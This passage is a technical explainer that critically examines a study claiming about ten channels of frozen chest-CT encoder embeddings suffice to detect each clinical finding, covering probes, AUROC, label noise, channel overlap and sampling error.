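# Locating clinical findings in a few channels of frozen medical image encoders

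## Frozen encoders, channels and linear probes

A medical image encoder is a neural network that takes a scan, such as a chest CT, and outputs a fixed-length list of numbers called the scan's *embedding*. Each position in the list is a *channel*, so channel 570 is the 570th number in every scan's embedding. Researchers often keep a trained encoder *frozen*, meaning they leave its weights unchanged, and fit a much smaller model on its embeddings, because this takes far less work than training a new network for every disease.

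A *finding* is an abnormality that a radiologist reports as present or absent, such as emphysema or pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). If a computer can use a frozen encoder's embeddings to tell which patients have an effusion, the embeddings must contain information about it, and one can ask which channels carry that information. In *Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders*, Nooralahzadeh, Bogensperger and colleagues (2026) report that about ten of the 1,152 channels in a chest CT encoder are enough to detect each finding. How far this result shows where a finding is encoded depends on the methods behind it, which are simple and easy to over-interpret.

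### From scan to embedding

A CT scan is a three-dimensional grid of small boxes called voxels. Each voxel holds a density on the Hounsfield scale, where air is near −1,000 and dense bone is around +1,000. A chest radiograph is a flat grid of pixels, made from a single projection through the body. Encoders process both in much the same way. They compute numbers for many small regions of the image, then update each region's numbers over many layers using the numbers from other regions. The final step, called *pooling*, merges the numbers from all the regions into one list.

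*Pillar-0* (Agrawal, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents encoders of the same name for several parts of the body. The chest encoder was trained on 86,411 CTs from the University of California, San Francisco, and its embedding has 1,152 channels. *Merlin* (Blankemeier, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) presents an encoder for abdominal CT. It was trained on 15,331 Stanford scans, and its embedding has 512 channels.

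The encoders compress each scan heavily. Pillar-0 divides a chest volume of 256 × 256 × 256 voxels into 65,536 blocks of 8 × 8 × 4 voxels and reduces them to 1,152 numbers. (The network receives each block in several contrast settings, such as those for lung, soft tissue and bone.) Merlin's last layer before pooling is a grid of 7 × 7 × 10 regions with 2,048 numbers each, or about a million numbers in total, while its embedding has 512.

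### Training on reports, or on images alone

Pillar-0 and Merlin both learned from scans paired with their radiology reports. A second network, the text encoder, turns each report into an embedding that can be compared with the scan's. Training pushes each scan's embedding towards that of its own report and away from those of the other reports in the batch, which is called contrastive learning. Pillar-0's batches held up to 256 pairs, so each scan was compared with as many as 255 other patients' reports. Merlin was also trained to predict the diagnosis codes assigned for the patient's hospital visit. Contrastive learning was used earlier for radiographs. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) names ConVIRT as an early method for aligning medical images with text, followed by GLoRIA, which refined the alignment to sub-regions of the image.

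Nobody has to label effusions by hand, because the training rewards any number that helps distinguish one patient's report from another's, and the presence of an effusion helps do this.

Other encoders are trained on images alone, without reports. *Vision Foundation Models in Radiology* (Vergara-Richart, Rafael-Palou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed such models, whose datasets ranged from under 100,000 samples to several million images. One type, the masked autoencoder, learns to fill in hidden parts of a scan. Blankemeier and colleagues suspect that this makes the embedding retain geometric detail, which helps with outlining organs but may make diseases harder to tell apart. In their tests of disease classification, 3D image-only networks had F1 scores 41% lower than Merlin's. (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of cases detected.) But they also developed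 Merlin, and they ran the comparison on abdominal scans, the kind it was trained on. On chest scans, Merlin only matched CT-FM, the CT encoder that Pai, Hadzic and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Vision Foundation Models for Computed Tomography*.

### Where a probe's weights come from

A *linear probe* scores a scan for one finding by a weighted sum of its channels:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_D x_D

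Here x₁ to x_D are the scan's D channels and w₁ to w_D are the weights for that finding. The probe is deliberately simple because a large network on top of the embedding might compute the finding itself, making it unclear whether the encoder or the classifier was responsible. A weighted sum can only pick up information that the encoder has already made linearly readable.

The simplest way to get weights is to subtract averages, which gives a *mean-difference probe*. Suppose an embedding has three channels, with averages of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 over scans with an effusion and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 over scans without one. The weights are the differences: 0.6, 0 and 0.4. A new scan with channel values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 then scores 0.48 + 0 + 0.16 = 0.64. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also divide the weights by their overall length, which scales every score by the same factor and so doesn't change the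 order of the scans. They call the method training-free because it involves no step-by-step optimisation, but it still needs a set of labelled scans, called the *calibration set*.

A *trained linear head* has the same formula, but an optimiser repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce errors on labelled scans, usually many of them. The head that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues use for comparison was trained on about 39,000 volumes, while their calibration set for Pillar-0 has 600.

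Training a head takes more effort, but it can use information that averages miss. Suppose channel 1 holds the effusion signal plus an offset that varies from scanner to scanner, while channel 2 holds only the offset. Channel 2 has the same average with and without effusion, so a mean-difference probe gives it no weight, and the offset stays in the score as noise. A trained head can learn to cancel the offset by subtracting channel 2 from channel 1. The two methods would then give different answers about whether channel 2 matters for effusion, and neither answer would be wrong. A list of important channels therefore depends on both the embedding and the method, which is a first reason for caution in saying "where" a finding is located.

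*Zero-shot prompting* requires an encoder trained alongside text, but no labelled scans. Hamamci, Er and colleagues (2024), in *Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography*, wrote two sentences for each finding, one stating that it is present and one that it is not. They compared the embeddings of both sentences with that of the scan and used the closer sentence as the prediction. Blankemeier and colleagues used a list of phrases for presence and another for absence ("large volume ascites present", "no ascites") and averaged the similarities.

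Zero-shot prompting uses nearly the same arithmetic as a linear probe. If the scan embedding x and the two sentence embeddings t₊ and t₋ are scaled to length one, the similarity to the first sentence minus the similarity to the second is x·t₊ − x·t₋, which equals x·(t₊ − t₋). This is also a weighted sum of channels, with weights that come from the two sentences. So when zero-shot prompting does badly, the embedding may still contain the finding, and the sentences may have supplied poor weights. Wording does matter in practice. Hamamci and colleagues tried seven prompts with CT-CLIP, their chest CT encoder, and kept the one that did best.

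### Scoring a probe

The usual measure of a probe is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen scan with the finding than to a randomly chosen scan without it. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

Suppose three positive scans score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two negative scans score 0.5 and 0.2. That gives six pairs:

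| | Negative scan, 0.5 | Negative scan, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive scan, 0.9 | right order | right order |
| Positive scan, 0.6 | right order | right order |
| Positive scan, 0.4 | wrong order | right order |

Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. (A tie would count as half.)

One can also compute an AUROC for a single channel, using its raw value as the score, and so rank channels for a finding before building any probe. A channel with an AUROC of 0.1 is as informative as one with 0.9, because a probe can give it a negative weight.

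The AUROC is calculated from pairs of positive and negative scans, so it does not depend on how rare the finding is. This helps when prevalence varies across findings, from roughly 7% to 45% in the data Nooralahzadeh and colleagues report, but it can also make a probe look more useful than it is. If 70 of 1,000 scans have the finding, a cutoff that catches 80% of the positives and wrongly flags 20% of the negatives produces 56 correct alarms and 186 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in four is correct, although this operating point would look respectable on an ROC curve.

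### What can be decoded and what is used

The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted linear classifiers to the layers of image networks and compared the classifiers to thermometers, which take a reading without changing what they measure. High probe accuracy shows that information can be decoded from a layer, but not that the network uses it.

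One of their results shows this gap clearly. On images of handwritten digits, a probe's test error fell from 8% to 2% after the images had passed through layers with random weights. The network had not yet learned anything, so it can hardly have been using the identity of the digits. The random layers had only spread the pixels out in a way that suited a weighted sum. Later layers cannot add information about the original image and can only rearrange what they receive. The paper illustrates this with a photograph of a lion next to a dump of the image file's raw code. The dump holds more information, but a person can recognise the lion only in the photograph.

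The embedding is a medical encoder's final output, so "used" has to mean used by a later system. To generate written reports with Merlin, Blankemeier and colleagues gave a language model the 7 × 7 × 10 grid of regions from before pooling, rather than the 512-channel embedding. Even if a probe could read pleural effusion from ten of those 512 channels without error, that wouldn't explain how the report generator produces the word "effusion". Showing that channels are used requires changing them and checking the output of the system that is supposed to depend on them.

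### From whole layers to single channels

Alain and Bengio probed whole layers. In ResNet-50, a standard network for photographs, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured, with almost no increases along the way. They did not examine which units within a layer carried the information. In 2017, Bau and colleagues studied single units with network dissection, which matches individual units to human concepts. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues applied sparse probing, in which a probe may use only a few units, to language models. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues continue this work, citing network dissection as the model for their channel ranking and applying the idea to the final embedding of a CT encoder.

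There is reason to doubt that individual channels of a contrastively trained embedding are meaningful. Contrastive training typically compares embeddings by the angle between them. Rotating all scan and report embeddings in the same way mixes the channels but preserves these angles, so the value of the training objective doesn't change. The objective therefore doesn't reward aligning effusion with a few channels. The architecture and optimiser may still favour some axes over others, so experiments are needed to test whether such alignment occurs. An alternative is to use sparse autoencoders, which learn a new set of features from the raw channels.

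### Reports as the source of labels

Every probe requires labels showing which scans have the finding, even if only for testing. Labeling tens of thousands of CTs by hand is impractical, so software extracts the labels from radiology reports.

CT-RATE, the main dataset here, pairs 25,692 chest CTs from 21,304 patients with their reports, all from one hospital in Istanbul. Hamamci and colleagues annotated 1,000 reports by hand for 18 findings, fine-tuned the language model RadBERT on them, and used it to label the rest. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (Wald, Hamamci and colleagues, 2025) uses the dataset's exclusion lists to leave out a few head CTs that had been included by mistake.

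RadChest-CT comes from Duke University. In *Machine-Learning-Based Multiple Abnormality Prediction with Large-Scale Chest Computed Tomography Volumes*, Draelos, Dov and colleagues (2020) assembled 36,316 scans and extracted 83 labels with hand-written rules and lists of synonyms, so that "enlarged heart" counts as cardiomegaly. The rules must also handle a sentence about an old nodule that is no longer visible. The rules reached an average F-score of 0.976, and the labels then served as ground truth. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues use 3,630 of the scans and report 84 labels.

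That F-score measures how well the software reads reports, not whether the radiologist mentioned everything in the scan. Agrawal and colleagues, who label their own scans with a language model, treat any finding the report leaves out as absent and acknowledge that this may add noise. Their radiologists reviewed 20 reports for each type of scan and agreed with every label, which suggests that the language model labels reports accurately but does not show whether the reports omit findings. If a report omits a small hiatal hernia and a probe correctly detects it, the detection is scored as a false positive.

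In the Duke data, a scan that is negative for effusion usually shows several other abnormalities. The average scan has ten, and fewer than 1% of scans have none of the 83 abnormalities in the label set. A probe for effusion therefore compares two groups of patients who may differ in many ways besides the fluid.

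## How the concept channel probe picks ten channels for each finding

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' *concept channel probe*, or CCP-K, is a mean-difference probe that uses only K channels for each finding. Most of their results come from CCP-10, which uses ten. Each step is a short calculation on stored numbers, but several choices in the method affect what the final lists of channels mean.

### From 600 scans to a yes or no

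The encoder runs once on each scan, and the researchers store the embedding. For Pillar-0, the calibration set becomes a table with 600 rows, one for each scan, and 1,152 columns, one for each channel. All later steps work on tables like this and don't need the images or the encoder.

To rank the channels for one of CT-RATE's 18 findings, pair every calibration scan that has the finding with every scan that doesn't. Then, for each channel j, calculate

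A_j = (pairs in which the positive scan has the higher value of x_j) / (all pairs)

This is the channel's own AUROC, A_j. Subtracting one half gives its *selectivity*, A_j − ½, which is zero for a channel at chance. With 18 findings and 1,152 channels, there are 20,736 selectivities. For each finding, the method keeps the K channels with the highest selectivity.

The weights come from averages over those K channels alone. If μ⁺ is the list of averages over positive scans and μ⁻ is the list over negative scans, then

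w = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖

where the bars stand for the length of the list of differences (the square root of the sum of their squares). A new scan's score is the sum of w_j x_j over the K channels. If the score reaches a threshold τ, the probe marks the finding as present.

Here is an invented example with four channels and K = 2:

| Channel | AUROC | Selectivity | Average, finding present | Average, finding absent |
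|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | +0.32 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.74 | +0.24 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.55 | +0.05 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.12 | −0.38 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The method keeps A and B. Their differences are 0.4 and 0.3, and dividing each by their combined length of 0.5 gives weights of 0.8 and 0.6. A new scan with values of 0.7 in A and 0.4 in B scores 0.56 + 0.24 = 0.80. With a threshold of 0.75, the probe would mark the finding as present.

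Nooralahzadeh and colleagues set the threshold differently for each task. For classification, they use the threshold whose point on the ROC curve is closest to the ideal corner, where the probe catches every positive scan with no false positives. For writing reports, they use the threshold with the best F1 on the calibration set. F1 depends on how common the finding is, whereas the ROC criterion does not. The same scan can therefore count as positive for a finding in one task and negative in the other.

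In both cases, the threshold is set on the same 600 scans used for the ranking and the weights. The channels were chosen because they separated those scans best, so they will tend to separate new scans slightly less well. The threshold may therefore be a little off for new patients. This doesn't affect AUROC, which doesn't use a threshold.

### Labels in a "training-free" method

Although CCP involves no optimisation, it uses labels to set the ranking, the weights and the thresholds, and a further 800 labelled scans to choose K. A hospital with no labelled scans could use zero-shot prompting but could not fit a CCP. CCP needs far fewer labelled volumes than the trained linear head, 1,400 in total compared with about 39,000.

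### Why rare findings don't distort the ranking

A finding's prevalence distorts many ways of ranking channels. If 7% of scans have a finding, always predicting "absent" is 93% accurate, so ranking by accuracy would favor channels that rarely indicate the finding. Ranking by AUROC avoids this because AUROC is the fraction of positive-negative pairs in the right order. With ten copies of every negative scan, both the total number of pairs and the number in the right order would grow tenfold, so the fraction would stay the same. The mean-difference weights are also unaffected by prevalence, because each average is taken within one group.

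Prevalence still affects how precisely a channel's AUROC can be estimated from the 600 scans. At 7% prevalence, 42 scans are positive, and the AUROC of a channel unrelated to the finding would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.046, according to the standard formula for rank statistics. At 45% prevalence, 270 scans are positive, and the typical difference is about 0.024.

These errors matter because the method searches 1,152 channels and keeps the best ten. Even if every channel were uninformative and independent of the others, the tenth-best would have an AUROC of about 0.61 for the rarer finding and 0.56 for the more common one. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues fit a probe whenever a finding has at least five positive calibration scans. With only five positives among 600 scans, the tenth-best uninformative channel would have an AUROC of roughly 0.8.

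All 18 CT-RATE findings meet this minimum, but a few of the rarest labels in the other two datasets do not. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their channel estimates vary more for rare findings. Channels that rank highly by chance can't explain a good result on separate test scans, because the luck would not carry over. But chance can still affect which channels make the list, so a different 600 scans could produce a different selection.

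### Channels that the ranking passes over

Channel D in the example separates the two groups best, since an AUROC of 0.12 is as informative as one of 0.88. But the published formula ranks channels by signed selectivity, which puts D last. Ranking by distance from chance, |A_j − ½|, would put D first.

The training objective doesn't favour channels that rise with a finding over channels that fall, because its value stays the same if one channel's sign is reversed in every scan and report embedding, or if all the embeddings are rotated together. Unless the architecture favours one direction, an encoder could have about as many channels that fall with effusion as channels that rise. The probe lists the ten channels that rise most reliably, so it may miss more informative channels that fall.

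The ranking also considers each channel separately. If the top ten all carry the same signal with the same noise, together they contain little more information than one of them. A channel that is useless alone but would cancel noise in another is left out, because its own AUROC is near 0.5. Finding the best set of ten would require comparing combinations of channels, and there are too many to try them all.

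### Why ten

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues chose K on 800 training volumes that did not overlap with the 600. They tried 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and all 1,152 channels, and settled on 10, the smallest K whose mean AUROC across the findings was within 0.005 of the full embedding's. They also used 10 for Merlin, without repeating the selection.

The choice of ten channels depends partly on the selection rule. Five channels were too few and ten were enough, but nobody tested six to nine. A tolerance of 0.002 or 0.01 might have given a different number. The rule also uses an average, so restricting the probe to ten channels could lower the score for one finding by 0.03 as long as the other findings kept the average within the tolerance. Some findings may need fewer than ten channels, and others may need more.

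The comparison in the rule is also easier to meet than "the full embedding" suggests, because it uses a mean-difference probe on all 1,152 channels. Such a probe can get worse as channels are added, since its weights don't account for noise. Suppose one channel averages 0.6 with a finding and 0.3 without, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the values follow a bell curve, this channel alone has an AUROC of 0.86. A second channel averages 6 with the finding and 4 without, with a standard deviation of 4, and has an AUROC of 0.64. The differences are 0.3 and 2, so the second channel gets almost seven times the weight of the first. Its values also vary much more, so it dominates the score. Together, the two channels have an AUROC of about 0.64, well below that of the first channel alone.

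Although CCP-10 matches the full mean-difference probe, the other 1,142 channels may still contain more information about the finding. The trained linear head is a stricter comparison because it can learn to discount noisy channels, and it scores higher than CCP-10.

### The channels and their overlaps

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues publish the ten channels for each of the 18 findings. They call each set a circuit, although it is a list of unconnected positions in the embedding. The table below lists the channels in numerical order, with similar findings next to each other. Its columns divide the embedding into thirds of 384 channels, which appear to correspond to three spatial scales in Pillar-0.

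| Finding | Channels 1–384 | Channels 385–768 | Channels 769–1,152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arterial wall calcification | 97 | 490, 564, 588, 607 | 792, 889, 897, 981, 1145 |
| Coronary artery wall calcification | – | 407, 490, 564, 588, 607 | 792, 889, 897, 981, 1145 |
| Hiatal hernia (stomach pushed up through the diaphragm) | – | 407, 457, 490, 521, 588, 607 | 875, 981, 1078, 1126 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | – | 423, 429, 607, 761 | 792, 813, 897, 1045, 1103, 1145 |
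| Mosaic attenuation (patchwork of lighter and darker lung) | – | – | 784, 813, 858, 879, 894, 897, 982, 1007, 1045, 1103 |
| Lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes) | – | 549, 604, 634 | 813, 897, 901, 985, 1045, 1072, 1137 |
| Pleural effusion | – | 395, 444, 446, 498, 552, 560, 570, 609, 659, 761 | – |
| Pericardial effusion (fluid around the heart) | – | 446, 552, 560, 570, 609, 627, 761 | 872, 923, 1087 |
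| Medical material (such as tubes and implants) | – | 429, 457, 525, 589 | 848, 870, 904, 923, 941, 1110 |
| Peribronchial thickening (thickened tissue around the airways) | 239 | 429, 457, 484, 564 | 771, 792, 885, 904, 1069 |
| Emphysema | – | 385, 429, 545, 716 | 771, 792, 1009, 1069, 1100, 1107 |
| Bronchiectasis (widened airways) | – | 397, 454, 545, 577, 716 | 781, 961, 1000, 1100, 1107 |
| Pulmonary fibrotic sequela (scarring) | – | 454, 559, 578, 586, 613, 680, 727, 751 | 1064, 1066 |
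| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | – | 483, 584, 586, 613, 623, 751 | 851, 967, 968, 1039 |
| Lung opacity | – | 404, 517, 594, 595, 602, 648, 707, 719, 721, 743 | – |
| Interlobular septal thickening (thickened partitions in the lung) | – | 428, 482, 719, 721, 740, 743 | 927, 1013, 1072, 1097 |
| Consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or cells) | – | 413, 418, 426, 549, 551, 600, 648, 689, 730 | 901 |
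| Lung nodule | – | 386, 442, 462, 508, 528, 543, 557, 643, 661, 663 | – |
| **Entries in total** | **2** | **105** | **73** |

The overlap counts here come from comparing these lists; Nooralahzadeh and colleagues do not report them. Arterial wall and coronary artery calcification share nine of their ten channels, pleural and pericardial effusion share six, and hiatal hernia and coronary calcification share five. Six other pairs share four channels each, including cardiomegaly with mosaic attenuation and emphysema with bronchiectasis.

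The 180 entries contain 121 different channels. Most of these, 81, appear in only one list, and 40 appear in two or more. Channels 792 and 897 each appear in five. Summed over all 153 pairs of findings, the lists share 86 channels, far more than the 13 or so expected from random lists of ten.

Some of the sharing makes anatomical sense, since both kinds of calcification are calcium deposits in artery walls and both effusions are fluid collections in the chest. The two calcification probes have nine channels in common, so they will usually give similar scores to the same scan. They are better described as one detector of calcified arteries with two slightly different settings than as detectors of two separately located findings.

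Hiatal hernia and coronary calcification are harder to explain this way, since they affect different organs. But both are more common in older people, and the ranking cannot separate a finding from whatever accompanies it. For example, a channel that perfectly indicated pleural effusion and nothing else could still rank in the top ten for pericardial effusion. If 60% of patients with pericardial effusion also had pleural effusion, compared with 10% of other patients, the channel's AUROC for pericardial effusion would be 0.75, counting ties as half.

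The original lists rank the channels for each finding. Channel 897 ranks first for cardiomegaly, lymphadenopathy and mosaic attenuation, and channel 792 ranks first for both kinds of calcification. A high value in either channel therefore does not identify which finding is present.

Related findings can also share very few channels. Consolidation is a dense form of lung opacity, but the two lists have only channel 648 in common. This doesn't necessarily mean that the encoder represents them separately, because a channel ranked tenth for one finding and eleventh for the other counts as unshared even if its AUROC is nearly the same for both. Lung nodule is the only finding whose ten channels appear in no other list.

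### Three spatial scales in one embedding

In their introduction, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ask which spatial resolution carries the information about findings. Their table lists channels only by number, but those numbers may help identify the resolution because of how Pillar-0 builds its embedding.

Pillar-0 uses an architecture that *Atlas* (Agrawal, Lian and colleagues, 2025) introduced for very large images. The network divides the image into a grid of small patches, then makes coarser versions of the grid by merging neighbouring positions and keeping the highest value in each group. The scales exchange information during processing, and the network drops the finest remaining scale after each stage until only the coarsest is left. The original design uses only this last scale as its output, which would have 384 numbers in the small version, the width of the network.

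The Pillar-0 paper by Agrawal and colleagues confirms that the encoder is the small version of Atlas with three stages, but its description of the architecture doesn't explain where the 1,152 numbers come from. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) supply the missing step in *Decoupling Perception from Generation for Agentic 3D CT Report Generation*, which describes a report-writing system they built on the frozen chest encoder. They keep each channel's highest value over all positions in the output of each stage, then join the three resulting lists of 384 numbers into one list of 1,152.

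The order of the three lists is less certain. If they follow the order of the stages, the first third of the embedding comes from the finest scale and the last third from the coarsest. Token counts help identify the middle scale. A chest volume starts as 65,536 patches. Merging groups of 4 × 4 × 4 patches would leave 1,024 positions, and merging again would leave 16. Wang and colleagues use a grid of 1,024 positions, which they call "scale-1". In the Atlas paper's numbering, scale 1 is the finest, so their label fits the middle scale only if they count from zero.

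A reversed order would still leave the middle scale in the middle, so the 105 entries in channels 385–768 probably come from it either way. What depends on the order is whether the nearly empty first third is the finest scale or the coarsest. Stage order is the more natural reading, and it implies that only two of the 180 entries, channels 97 and 239, come from the finest scale. An even spread would have put 60 there. (The counts are the same if the numbering of the channels starts at zero.)

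Wang and colleagues also have a result that fits the large share of the middle scale. They used frozen Pillar-0 embeddings, with no further training, to find the scan that belongs to a given report. The correct scan was among the top five for 6.4% of reports when they used only the 384 numbers from the grid of 1,024 positions, and for 7.9% when they used all 1,152. It was among the top 50 for 27.9% of reports with either version. One third of the embedding therefore gave most of the full embedding's retrieval accuracy, although they did not test the other two thirds separately.

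If the 256 voxels across a scan cover 35 cm, the positions at the three scales are about 1 cm, 4 cm and 18 cm wide. Mosaic attenuation, a pattern spread through the lungs, has all ten of its channels in the last third, which would suit a coarse scale. But lung nodules are at most 3 cm across, and all ten of their channels are in the middle third. If the channels follow stage order, none of the ten for nodules, the smallest of these findings, come from the finest scale.

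Positions at the coarser scales also receive information from the finer positions beneath them, so a middle-scale channel can respond to something much smaller than 4 cm. In tests on photographs, Agrawal, Lian and colleagues found that a two-scale network classified 72.0% of images correctly when information could pass in both directions between the scales, and 65.1% when it could not.

The scales also differ in how many layers process them. Pillar-0's stages have two, two and eight layers of this multi-scale processing, so the finest scale's output comes after two layers, the middle one's after four and the coarsest one's after twelve. Findings may be hard to read from the finest scale because its output has passed through only two of these layers, whatever its resolution. Alain and Bengio saw a similar pattern in ResNet-50, where linear probes made fewer errors at later layers.

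Taking the highest value over all positions may add to the problem, because at the finest scale a single unusual patch among 65,536 can set a channel's value for the whole scan, even if that patch has nothing to do with the finding. Fitting a ten-channel probe separately within each third, with channels ranked by distance from chance, would show how much the finest scale contains about the finding. It would not separate the effect of resolution from that of depth of processing, because the two change together in this encoder.

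## Ten channels compared with the full embedding

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested their probes on the 1,564 CT volumes of CT-RATE's official validation split. They used none of these scans to rank channels, compute weights or choose K. The table gives the mean AUROC over the 18 findings.

| Method | Labelled scans used to fit it | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 0 | 0.682 |
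| Mean-difference probe, 1 channel | 600 | 0.752 |
| Mean-difference probe, 10 channels (CCP-10) | 600 | 0.798 |
| Mean-difference probe, 50 channels | 600 | 0.804 |
| Mean-difference probe, all 1,152 channels | 600 | 0.793 |
| Trained linear head, all 1,152 channels | about 39,000 | 0.833 |

According to the abstract, about ten channels "match full-feature classification performance". They do match the mean-difference probe on all 1,152 channels, which scores 0.005 lower than the ten, but not the trained linear head on the same 1,152 channels, which scores 0.035 higher. What the result shows about where findings are encoded depends on which of these two better represents the full embedding.

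### From one channel to 1,152

A single channel per finding averages 0.752, which is 85% of the way from chance to the ten-channel score. But some findings share a top channel. Cardiomegaly, lymphadenopathy and mosaic attenuation do, for example, so their one-channel probes rank the 1,564 scans identically. The average can therefore be fairly high even though some probes cannot distinguish one finding from another.

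Nine more channels raise the mean by 0.046, and the next forty raise it by 0.006. Using all 1,152 then lowers it by 0.011. Mean-difference weights don't discount noisy channels, so extra channels can lower the score.

Differences of about 0.005 are roughly as large as the sampling error. Ko, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *JECT*, compared their own chest CT encoder with Pillar-0 on 1,544 of CT-RATE's validation scans and found a difference in mean AUROC of 0.026, with a 95% interval from 0.021 to 0.031, or 0.005 either way. Two probes on the same encoder probably make more similar errors than two encoders do, which would narrow the interval. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues publish intervals for their report-writing results but not for the difference between ten channels and all of them. It is safer to say that ten channels do as well as the full embedding than to say that they do better.

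### How much the prompts matter

The ten-channel probe beats zero-shot prompting by 0.116, a much larger margin. The wording of the prompts may explain part of this gap. For Pillar-0, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used the sentence pair "c is present." and "c is not present.", where c is the finding's name. They took this pair from the work on CT-CLIP, a different encoder.

In *NV-Reason-CT*, Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the same pair of sentences on Merlin with 3,002 chest volumes from CT-RATE and got a mean AUROC of 0.593. Changing the second sentence to "No" followed by the finding's name raised the score to 0.662. This increase of 0.069 is more than half the margin between zero-shot prompting and CCP-10 on Pillar-0, although Pillar-0 might respond differently because Merlin was trained on abdominal scans.

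The reports an encoder was trained on may also affect how well text prompts work. Myronenko and colleagues obtained 0.816 by zero-shot prompting with COLIPRI, a chest CT encoder trained on CT-RATE's own scans and reports, whereas Pillar-0 was trained on another hospital's reports. The low score of 0.682 therefore applies only to these prompts and this encoder, and doesn't show that text prompts in general do worse than ten channels.

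### Findings that gain and findings that lose

For some findings, the difference between ten channels and the full embedding is larger than the average difference. This table gives the four largest gains from using only ten channels, the four largest losses, and two findings for comparison.

| Finding | Ten channels | All 1,152 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodule | 0.734 | 0.683 | +0.051 |
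| Atelectasis | 0.746 | 0.697 | +0.049 |
| Pericardial effusion | 0.813 | 0.767 | +0.046 |
| Medical material | 0.889 | 0.849 | +0.040 |
| Arterial wall calcification | 0.864 | 0.863 | +0.001 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.928 | 0.944 | −0.016 |
| Bronchiectasis | 0.727 | 0.753 | −0.026 |
| Hiatal hernia | 0.652 | 0.679 | −0.027 |
| Peribronchial thickening | 0.717 | 0.744 | −0.027 |
| Interlobular septal thickening | 0.823 | 0.861 | −0.038 |

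Ten channels do better than the full embedding on nine of the 18 findings and worse on the other nine. The largest loss in the paper's table is 0.038, for interlobular septal thickening, although the text gives hiatal hernia as the largest. Hiatal hernia and peribronchial thickening both lose 0.027.

The small average advantage of ten channels depends on the four findings at the top of the table. Over the other 14, the probe on all channels is ahead by about 0.008 on average. It does better mostly on diseases of the lung tissue and airways, including emphysema, scarring, and the thickening and widened airways listed above. These findings may need more channels because they take many forms, although lung nodules and collapsed lung tissue also vary, and the ten channels do better on those. The comparison covers only 18 findings and one calibration set, so this pattern may not be real.

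The sampling error is also larger for an individual finding than for the mean. If 7% of the 1,564 test scans have a finding, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.02. The error in the difference between two probes is smaller because both score the same scans, but a gap of 0.01 for one finding is still weak evidence of a real difference.

AUROC varies far more between findings than between the two probes. With ten channels, it ranges from 0.652 for hiatal hernia to 0.928 for pleural effusion. The ten-channel hernia probe ranks about 35% of positive-negative pairs in the wrong order, and using all the channels only reduces this to 32%. Saying that ten channels "suffice" for hernia would be misleading, because the full-embedding probe they come close to also detects it poorly.

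### Noise from a thousand extra weights

The probe on all 1,152 channels estimates a weight for every channel from the same 600 scans. Even if a channel is unrelated to a finding, its average will differ slightly between the positive and negative scans by chance, and the probe fits this difference as if it were real. Each of these errors has little effect alone, but a thousand of them together can obscure the signal.

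As an idealised example of how large the effect can be, suppose that every channel has variance one within each group of scans and that the channels are independent. The true difference between the group averages for channel j is δ_j. With n₊ positive and n₋ negative calibration scans, the estimated difference is δ_j plus an error with variance 1/n₊ + 1/n₋.

The probe uses the estimated differences as weights. On average, a positive scan then scores higher than a negative one by the sum of each weight times the true difference. The estimation errors roughly cancel in this sum, leaving about |δ|², the sum of the squared true differences. But the variance of the scores within each group is the sum of the squared weights, so every squared error adds to it. With D channels, the variance is about |δ|² + D(1/n₊ + 1/n₋).

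Dividing the gap between the groups by the standard deviation of the scores gives the separation d′, which determines the AUROC:

d′ = |δ|² / √(|δ|² + D(1/n₊ + 1/n₋))

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The √2 appears because the AUROC compares two scans, each with its own random variation.

Suppose that 60 of the 600 calibration scans have the finding and that only ten channels carry information about it, each with a true difference of 0.4. Then |δ|² = 10 × 0.16 = 1.6, and each weight's error has a variance of 1/60 + 1/540, or about 0.0185. These errors add 10 × 0.0185 ≈ 0.19 to the variance of the scores when only the ten informative channels are used, and 21.3 when all 1,152 are used.

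| Channels in the probe | Calibration scans | Variance from errors in the weights | d′ | Expected AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten informative ones | 600 | 0.19 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Those ten and 40 others chosen at random | 600 | 0.93 | 1.01 | 0.76 |
| All 1,152 | 600 | 21.3 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| All 1,152 | 39,000 | 0.33 | 1.15 | 0.79 |

With 600 scans, the full probe falls almost to chance, even though its input includes the ten informative channels, because there are too few scans to fit so many weights. The same simple method recovers nearly all of the loss with 39,000 scans, one in ten of them positive.

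The example favors the ten-channel probe because it assumes the right ten channels are already known. A true difference of 0.4 gives a single channel an AUROC of only 0.61, which is hard to distinguish from chance among 1,152 channels. Ranking the channels on the same 600 scans would identify about six of the ten, and the probe's AUROC would be closer to 0.7 than 0.8. Pillar-0's best channels are much stronger than those in the example, and the top one alone averages an AUROC of 0.752.

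### Why the full probe does not collapse

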